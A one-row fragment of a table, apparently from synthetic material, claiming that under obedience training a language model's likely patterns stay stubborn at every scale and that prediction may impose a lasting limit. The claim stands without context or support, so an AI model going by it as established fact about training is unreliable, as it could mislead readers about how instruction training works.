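| Obedience training | Likely patterns stay stubborn at every size, even with more varied training | Prediction may impose a lasting limit |
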